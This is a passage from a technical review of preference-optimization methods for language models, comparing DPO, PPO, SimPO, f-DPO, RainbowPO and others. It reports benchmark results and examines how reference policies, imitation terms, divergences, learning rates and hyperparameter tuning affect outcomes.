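| Version | AlpacaEval, 7B | Arena-Hard, 7B | AlpacaEval, 14B | Arena-Hard, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMoPO | 58.5 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 73.4 |
| With a reference model | 43.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 | 65.6 |
| Without length normalization | 40.5 | 62.0 | 50.3 | 72.0 |

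These are Qwen2.5 models, and the AlpacaEval scores are raw win rates. Adding a reference lowered all four scores. I think this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reference changes the scale of the scores that $\beta$ multiplies, so a fair test would need to retune $\beta$ for each version. By contrast, in an experiment described in the survey by Liu and colleagues, DPO consistently beat two reference-free variants, and a strong, well-matched reference improved it considerably.

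### Regrouping a published benchmark

Liu and colleagues also benchmarked nine methods in their survey, which lets us check whether having a reference policy predicts anything. They followed Meng and colleagues' training setup with four starting models and averaged scores on six tests of instruction following, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge.

Four of the nine methods use a reference policy: DPO, IPO, KTO and R-DPO (DPO with a length penalty). RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO, ORPO and SimPO do not. Zhao and colleagues list SLiC-HF, which is SLiC trained on human feedback, as having a reference, but the formula in the benchmark has none. The first two columns of scores below are group averages calculated from Liu and colleagues' table. The rest come from Meng and colleagues' AlpacaEval results for the same nine methods.

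| Starting model | General ability: reference | General ability: no reference | AlpacaEval: reference | AlpacaEval: SimPO | AlpacaEval: other four without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | 26.98 | 27.42 | 14.4 | 21.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 34.38 | 33.78 | 16.1 | 22.0 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 34.10 | 33.26 | 24.7 | 32.1 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.05 | 37.96 | 37.5 | 44.7 | 28.9 |

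On general ability, the reference-free and reference groups differ by less than one point for every starting model. The reference-free group leads only on Mistral-7B-Base, and without ORPO it would trail there by 0.6 points. ORPO scored 28.4 on the instruction-following test, where no other method scored above 12.9.

The one result that supports classifying methods by whether they use a reference model is on Mistral-7B-Instruct, where all four methods that use one beat all five that don't. But the narrowest gap was 0.3 points, and the two groups overlap on the other three models.

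The survey describes ORPO as the best method on both base models, but its table gives ORPO 34.5 on Llama-3-8B-Base, behind SLiC-HF (35.1), KTO (34.8) and SimPO (34.7).

The benchmark doesn't measure whether people or a judge prefer the responses, which is what the methods were trained for. Mistral-7B-Instruct started at 34.9 and scored lower after training with any of the nine methods. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only RRHF raised the score, by 0.1, so for these two models the table mostly ranks methods by how little they lowered it.

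The AlpacaEval columns show larger differences, but they don't support the grouping either. On all four models, SimPO beat every other method, while the other reference-free methods scored lower on average than the reference group. Averaging all five reference-free methods would hide this. SimPO's lead may be partly due to tuning, since Meng and colleagues searched 12 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO but three values of $\beta$ for DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues, who tuned both more evenly, found no consistent difference between scores with and without a reference.

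### Imitation and learning rate as anchors

The four weaker reference-free methods also share an imitation term. Meng and colleagues tested the effect of this term by adding one to SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The AlpacaEval win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%, but the GSM8K score rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, closer to the starting model's 68.7%.

The same pattern appears across methods. On both Llama 3 models in their main experiments, all four losses with an imitation term did better on GSM8K than all five losses without one:

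| Starting model | Before | With imitation term | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 46.3 | 44.3–50.0 | 22.7–39.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 68.7 | 64.6–67.4 | 43.9–58.2 |

DPO, IPO, KTO and R-DPO all use reference policies but are still in the last column. The pattern was less clear for the Mistral models. RRHF fell to 4.8% on Mistral-Base despite its imitation term, so having one does not guarantee that a model retains its mathematical ability. But an imitation term was still a better predictor of retention than a reference policy.

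Li's results also fit this. The four losses that Li classifies as reference-free came 1st, 6th, 19th and 20th out of 20 on GSM8K, so the category did not predict rank. The two near the top, ORPO and CPO, also train the policy to imitate preferred responses. Imitation alone did well in that setting too, as supervised fine-tuning beat DPO by 5.3 points in a separate comparison.

Developers can also hold a policy in place by training it gently. SimPO's KL divergence from its starting model stayed fairly small even though nothing in the loss penalizes it. Meng and colleagues credit a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of large models. After users complained that the released Llama 3 model had lost general abilities, they retrained it at lower learning rates:

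| Learning rate | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 10⁻⁶ (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

The GSM8K scores come from a different test procedure, so they don't match the earlier ones. Halving the learning rate recovered almost all of the lost performance on mathematics and knowledge, but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 9.1 points. Gemma-2-9B, by contrast, kept its abilities at every learning rate tested, and Meng and colleagues don't know why.

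A reference policy did not prevent forgetting in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) either. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, DPO lowered the average of seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks by 2.8 points and SimPO by 3.3. The paper's own method, N-DPO, which combines length normalization with a term that maintains probability mass, lowered the average by 1.0.

### Changing the divergence

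The remaining option is to keep the reference policy but replace the KL divergence. Write $z = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the ratio of the two probabilities of a response. Many divergences are averages of some convex function $f(z)$ over the reference policy's responses. Repeating the DPO derivation with such a penalty gives $r = \beta f'(z) + \text{constant}$, and the constant cancels as before. The loss, known as f-DPO, is

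$$\mathcal{L}_{f\text{-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(z_w) - \beta f'(z_l)\big)$$

Hu and colleagues write that the derivative of $f$ replaces the logarithm. The usual KL divergence has $f(z) = z\log z$, which recovers DPO.

Chaoqi Wang and colleagues, who introduced f-DPO, wanted to preserve variety. The usual KL penalty averages over the policy's own responses, so it only lightly penalizes the policy for dropping responses that the reference would produce. Forward KL, whose score is $f'(z) = -1/z$, averages over the reference's responses instead, so it penalizes dropping them heavily.

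Audrey Huang and colleagues (2024) designed χPO to address overoptimization. It adds a chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence, which changes the score from $\log z$ to $z + \log z$, where $z$ is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. The added $z$ grows much faster than $\log z$, so it strongly discourages the policy from making any response many times more likely than the reference does.

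Two small cases show how each penalty affects the optimal policy. Both use $\beta = 0.1$, although the same $\beta$ does not mean the same strength under different divergences. In the first, introduced earlier, the reference model answers "Canberra" 20% of the time, and only that answer earns a reward of 1. In the second, the reference model writes some response once in a million attempts, and the reward model scores that response 2 points above everything else.

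| Optimal probability of the high-reward response | KL | Forward KL | KL plus chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common response (20% under the reference) | 99.98% | 92.2% | 97.7% |
| Rare response (one in a million) | 99.8% | 95.0% | 0.002% |

Forward KL leaves 7.8% of the probability on other answers in the first case, where KL leaves 0.02%. In the second case, both still move nearly all the probability onto a response that the reference almost never produces. If the reward model has overrated that response, which is likely because it was trained on few like it, the result is a badly overoptimized policy. The chi-squared penalty allows the response to become only about 18 times more likely, but it would apply the same limit to a rare response that was excellent.

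This is why Huang and colleagues can prove a better guarantee than DPO's. Their method only needs data that covers the policy it is compared with, not every possible policy.

Liu and colleagues' benchmark includes neither method. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the pairwise forward-KL loss scored 3.5 points below DPO at seven billion parameters and 4.4 points below it at 14 billion. These drops are larger than the effects of most changes to the loss. However, each problem in those tests has one correct answer, so the scores could not measure the variety that forward KL is meant to preserve.

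## Comparisons that change several axes at once

Most published comparisons test complete algorithms, because developers want to know which one to use. The table shows which of the five basic choices change between common pairs of methods. A dash means no change.

| Pair | Who writes the responses | Timing of judgements | What carries the reward | Loss | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO and PPO | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
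| DPO and iterative DPO | Changes | Changes | Adds a judge | – | Often changes |
| Iterative DPO and PPO | Lag changes | – | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| PPO and GRPO | – | – | – | Baseline changes | KL penalty moves |
| DPO and SimPO | – | – | Normalized by length | Adds a margin | Drops the reference |
| DPO and KTO, on the same pairs | – | – | – | Comparison and curve change | – |
| DPO and IPO | – | – | – | Curve changes | – |

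DPO and PPO, the pair most often compared, differ in every column, so comparing them can't show which choice affected the results. Even on the three broader axes that Raheja and Pochhi use, they differ on two, because PPO uses an explicit KL penalty and online data.

### PPO against DPO on dialogue and code

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked why DPO did so well on academic benchmarks when products such as ChatGPT used PPO. They compared DPO, iterative DPO and PPO on two dialogue and two programming datasets.

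In one comparison, Llama 2 7B was trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons between assistant responses, and scored by a reward model that played no part in training. The fine-tuned starting model scored 0.532, DPO 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. This is weak evidence by itself, because 72 fair coin flips, one for each prompt without a tie, would split at least this unevenly about a fifth of the time. Human raters also preferred PPO to DPO, by 45% to 29%.

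The gaps were much larger on programming. Programs that passed every test received a reward of 10 and the rest received 0, so PPO needed no learned reward model. The APPS scores below give the share of introductory problems that at least one of five programs solved. For CodeContests, each model generated 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten that had passed the public tests.

| Task and model | Fine-tuned model | Iterative DPO | PPO |
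|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, Code Llama 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| APPS, Code Llama 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| APPS, Code Llama 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, Code Llama 34B | 15.2% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

A model trained with ordinary DPO on the correct and incorrect programs in the CodeContests dataset solved none of the problems and often produced meaningless code. Xu and colleagues conclude that DPO has fundamental limitations. They also prove that every policy PPO can reach minimizes the DPO loss, but that DPO can also reach policies that favour responses missing from the data. Song and colleagues' three-response example is similar.

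The results on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, depend heavily on which pairs the researchers kept. Helpfulness here is a reward model's score relative to an existing model.

| Training pairs | DPO: helpfulness | DPO: safe responses | PPO: helpfulness | PPO: safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −1.62 | 71.8% | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8% | 5.88 | 92.6% |
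| Also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% | −8.04 | 94.9% |

PPO did better on both measures with all the pairs, but DPO did better on both after the heaviest filtering. The reward model learned only about safety from the remaining pairs, and the PPO policy often refused to answer. The paper's main results for this dataset compare DPO from the last row with PPO from the first, so the two methods trained on different pairs. The starting models also differed, because DPO's had extra fine-tuning on safe responses. Without it, only 55.4% of DPO's responses were safe. The same fine-tuning barely changed PPO's safety rate.

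Xu and colleagues also provide a rough test of Raheja and Pochhi's prediction that PPO should do better than DPO when preference data is narrow. Training on only one helpfulness subset of HH-RLHF lowered PPO's score from 0.718 to 0.602 and DPO's from 0.615 to 0.544. PPO's lead therefore shrank from 0.103 to 0.058, but PPO kept 38% of its improvement over the fine-tuned model, while DPO kept only 14%. Whether this supports the prediction depends on which comparison is used. The subset was also smaller as well as narrower, so its size may have affected the scores too.

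### PPO against DPO across preference datasets

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, varied the preference data as well as the algorithm. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open assistant model based on Llama 2, and averaged scores over six categories covering 11 benchmarks. The starting model scored 56.8.

"Unpacking DPO and PPO" (Ivison et al., 2024) first compares 14 preference datasets by training the same model on each with DPO. The average benchmark scores ranged from 51.5 for 2024 votes from the Chatbot Arena website to 61.0 for UltraFeedback. The paper then compares DPO with PPO on five datasets, using at most 60,908 pairs from each. DPO and PPO's reward model were trained on the same pairs.

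| Dataset | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. Under DPO, the average gap between any two datasets was 2.9 points, about four times PPO's average lead. Moving from the worst dataset to the best added 6.3 points with either algorithm, but comparing that range with PPO's average lead somewhat exaggerates the importance of data.

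Small changes in labelling can matter as much as the algorithm. UltraFeedback includes an overall score for each response and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness. Choosing pairs by the average of the separate scores instead of the overall score raised DPO's result from 60.3 to 61.0, which matches the average gain from switching to PPO. The strength of the models that wrote the responses mattered less. Subsets of 10,000 pairs from strong, medium-strength and weak models gave average scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5.

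PPO's lead was also uneven across abilities. It averaged 2.9 points on coding and 1.3 on reasoning, while DPO led by 2.5 on truthfulness. PPO's 2.3-point average lead on safety came almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where DPO scored 67.3 and PPO 79.4. On each of the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other.

Ivison and colleagues report that PPO's average lead over DPO is statistically significant. Individual results are less certain, because the same PPO setup on UltraFeedback scored 62.2 in the main comparison and 61.7 in an appendix. In a smaller test with Llama 3 8B, DPO scored 64.1 and PPO 64.9, although Ivison and colleagues write that DPO did better. Changing PPO's training prompts could reverse the ranking. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, PPO scored 65.8 on UltraFeedback prompts but 58.9 on a mixture with extra mathematics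 and code prompts, below the fine-tuned model's 61.3.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Both studies found that PPO outperformed DPO. Xu and colleagues emphasize DPO's limitations, while Ivison and colleagues say data quality matters more than the choice of algorithm.

Much of the difference comes from the tasks. The largest gaps in Xu and colleagues' results are on competitive programming, where PPO received almost perfect rewards from test cases. DPO instead trained on programs written by other people or, in the iterative version, on the model's own attempts. When the model produced no correct answer to an APPS problem, the researchers used one from the dataset as the chosen response. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, both algorithms learned from ordinary preference pairs, and PPO's rewards came from an imperfect reward model.

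The two studies also used different measures. Both trained models based on Llama 2 on HH-RLHF, but Xu and colleagues found a clear difference in reward, while Ivison and colleagues found a difference of 0.1 points in the benchmark average. A reward model used for evaluation may share some biases with the reward model that PPO trained against. The benchmark average includes factual knowledge, which hardly changed under any method. PPO's average lead on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.4 points, so the studies' findings on judged chat quality are closer than their headline results suggest.

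### The ablations closest to a single axis

Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO keeps the DPO loss and uses a learned reward model as the judge. On HH-RLHF, it closed 63% of the gap in reward between DPO and PPO. On SafeRLHF, it raised the share of safe responses to 99.9%, about the same as PPO, but helpfulness stayed low. DPO can therefore gain much of PPO's advantage in reward and safety without a change of loss. The comparison doesn't isolate one axis, because the source of the responses, the timing and the judge all changed, and each round used the latest policy as its reference.

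GPT-4's judgements give less support to this division of the gap. When GPT-4 compared each method's responses with the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, DPO and iterative DPO both won 55% of the time and PPO won 57%.

Ivison and colleagues tested the effect of lag within PPO. When the policy generated responses to 512 prompts at once instead of 64, training time fell from 60 hours to 12, and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. This test comes close to changing only one axis, but the score difference is about as large as the difference between the two scores they report for the same PPO setup.

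They also replaced PPO's 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same data. When the reward models were used only to pick the best of 16 responses, the larger one raised the improvement over the starting model from 5.8 to 10.3 points. In PPO training, it raised the average by 0.6 points, from 62.2 to 62.8, and most of that gain came from GSM8K. The runs with larger reward models also used a weaker KL penalty, so even this comparison changed more than the reward model.

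None of these tests controls the other choices as tightly as Tang and colleagues' online and offline experiments, which kept the IPO loss and the starting policy fixed.

### Taking DPO's variants apart

Another approach is to split the variants into components and test those. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao and colleagues sorted the changes made by ten methods into seven components, then added them to DPO separately and in combination. They generated five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and paired the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest.

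A mixed reference lies between DPO's reference policy and SimPO's constant margin. Contextual scaling multiplies the margin by a factor that is larger when the reference policy is more certain about its next tokens. Rejection sampling changes the data instead of the loss. It builds the preference pairs from responses selected to look more like the output of an optimal policy.

The table shows percentage-point changes in length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate, as judged by GPT-4. The DPO baseline scored 41.9%, and the final combination, RainbowPO, scored 51.7%.

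| Component | Added to DPO | Added to length-normalized DPO | Loss when removed from RainbowPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | +2.4 | – | 6.0 |
| Mixed reference | −1.7 | +3.2 | 1.1 |
| Contextual scaling | −0.7 | +1.7 | 3.1 |
| Rejection sampling | +1.0 | −1.1 | – |
| Target margin | −0.2 | −1.5 | – |
| Squared loss, as in IPO | −2.4 | – | – |
| Imitation term | – | −4.4 | – |

Length normalization produced the largest share of the gain. The mixed reference and contextual scaling lowered this score when added to ordinary DPO but raised it after length normalization, and rejection sampling did the reverse. The standard errors are about 0.8 points, so some of the smaller changes could be noise. Still, adding up the separate effects clearly does not predict the effect of a combination. Zhao and colleagues call the components mathematically orthogonal but acknowledge that they are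 not independent in practice.

One step in building RainbowPO adjusted the learning rate's warm-up period and left the loss unchanged. This added 1.1 points, as much as the final method lost when its mixed reference was removed. The researchers also chose components and settings by their AlpacaEval results, so the final score on that benchmark is probably somewhat too high.

RainbowPO covers only offline methods, so it can't separate the effect of when judgements are made from the effect of the loss. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a broader framework that includes DPO, IPO, SimPO and REINFORCE leave-one-out. The last is a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. Their ablations treat the objective, the number of responses per prompt, and the use of an implicit or explicit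 reward model as separate choices.

### How tuning creates and erases differences

Suppose two equally good methods have scores that follow the same normal distribution across hyperparameter settings, with a standard deviation of 4 points. On average, the best of three random settings will score about 3.4 points above the mean, and the best of 12 about 6.5 points above it. A researcher who tries 12 settings for a new method and three for DPO will therefore find, on average, that the new method scores about 3 points higher.

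Equal settings don't guarantee a fair comparison either. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* introduces two methods that learn from ratings as well as preferences, each with its own extra hyperparameter. These are their AlpacaEval win rates with Zephyr-7B:

| Value of the extra hyperparameter | ML-RDPO | RDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 for both | 17.7% | 23.4% |
| 1/100 for both | 23.5% | 16.0% |
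| Best value for each | 23.5% | 23.4% |

Either method can appear to win by at least 5 points, but they tie when each uses its best value.

Tuning can reverse the result of a comparison, as it did for PPO and iterative DPO on code. Xu and colleagues' first version of PPO solved 18.0% of introductory APPS problems with the 34-billion-parameter model, while iterative DPO solved 34.2%. Normalizing the advantages within each batch raised PPO to 38.1%, a larger batch raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%.

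The researchers tuned DPO less than PPO in that study. They tried several batch sizes for DPO but only one learning rate. They varied $\beta$ between 0.05 and 0.2, with little effect, but did not test 0.01, which worked best for Ivison and colleagues. PPO trained on code for 16 passes over the data, and the researchers kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. DPO trained for only one pass because more passes had made it worse. Even with better tuning, DPO might still have done badly on CodeContests, but the size of the gap between it and PPO is uncertain.

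In Zhao and colleagues' comparison of DPO and SimPO, SimPO led by 10.0 points on AlpacaEval after one pass over the data (48.0% against 38.0%). The lead fell to 4.8 points after three passes and further tuning of both methods. More training helped DPO but hardly helped SimPO, so comparing them after one pass had favoured SimPO.

Evidence from reinforcement learning on control tasks suggests that ranking algorithms fairly takes more tuning than getting a good result does. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between random seeds in 92% of cases. In continuous control, searches found strong settings well before the ranking of algorithms became stable, and the paper recommends 25 to 50 trials as a compromise. The right number may differ for language models, but Ivison and colleagues'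 pilot search for DPO covered only three learning rates and three values of $\beta$, at most nine combinations.

### Larger comparisons on newer models

The newer studies control more of the setup. Li ranks the choices by their effect on accuracy: model size (about 50 points), the broad type of training (about 10), online versus offline training (about 9), and the loss function (about 1). Most of these figures reflect changes to more than one axis, so they don't give a reliable ranking of the axes themselves.

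Most of the effect of size was already present before this training. On GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 3B started at 10.7% and Qwen 2.5 7B at 75.8%. The 3B model often ignored the required answer format, and it scored 62.9% under more lenient marking.

The figure for online against offline training is the 8.9-point gap between GRPO and DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, so it combines the effect of timing with the effects of the other four choices. GRPO's lead also depended on the model size and benchmark. DPO led by 1.5 points at 0.5 billion parameters, and the two were within 0.1 points of each other at 1.5 billion on MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark. Li did not run GRPO on the larger models.

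The choice of loss can also change accuracy by more than one point. Accuracy across the 20 offline losses ranged from 38.2% to 53.9%, although untuned settings probably account for some of that range. Among the online methods, applying GRPO's loss to whole responses instead of tokens lowered accuracy from 58.0% to 39.6%. The lower figure comes from an earlier checkpoint, but the same change lowered accuracy by 12.6 points in a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

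Li also ran a partial factorial experiment, testing some combinations of model size and fine-tuning method, to check whether SimPO's rise from last place to first came from model size or from LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. At three billion parameters, SimPO scored 6.9% with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. LoRA alone therefore did not cause the rise, but Li had no full fine-tuning runs at seven billion parameters, so the experiment cannot rule out a combined effect of model size and LoRA.

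Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses, tuning each separately, and found that SimPO scored 0.9 points above DPO on AlpacaEval with Llama 3.1 8B. SimPO led DPO by 10.0 and 4.8 points in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, but scored 11.5 points below it on GSM8K in Li's set of 20 losses. The models and tasks also differed, so tuning can't explain all of this variation.

In the newer results, as in the older ones, changing the loss curve usually matters little after tuning, but the newer results do not support a fixed order of importance for the other axes. Comparing responses in pairs made a clear difference on some tasks and almost none on others, and GRPO's advantage over DPO varied in the same way. Neither study tests Ivison and colleagues' finding that data matters more than the algorithm. Li's preference pairs all came from models' own answers to GSM8K problems, and Gorbatovski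 and colleagues did not compare different preference datasets for the same task. A direct test would train models with several tuned algorithms on each of several datasets, then measure how much of the variation in results comes from the data, the algorithm and their interaction.
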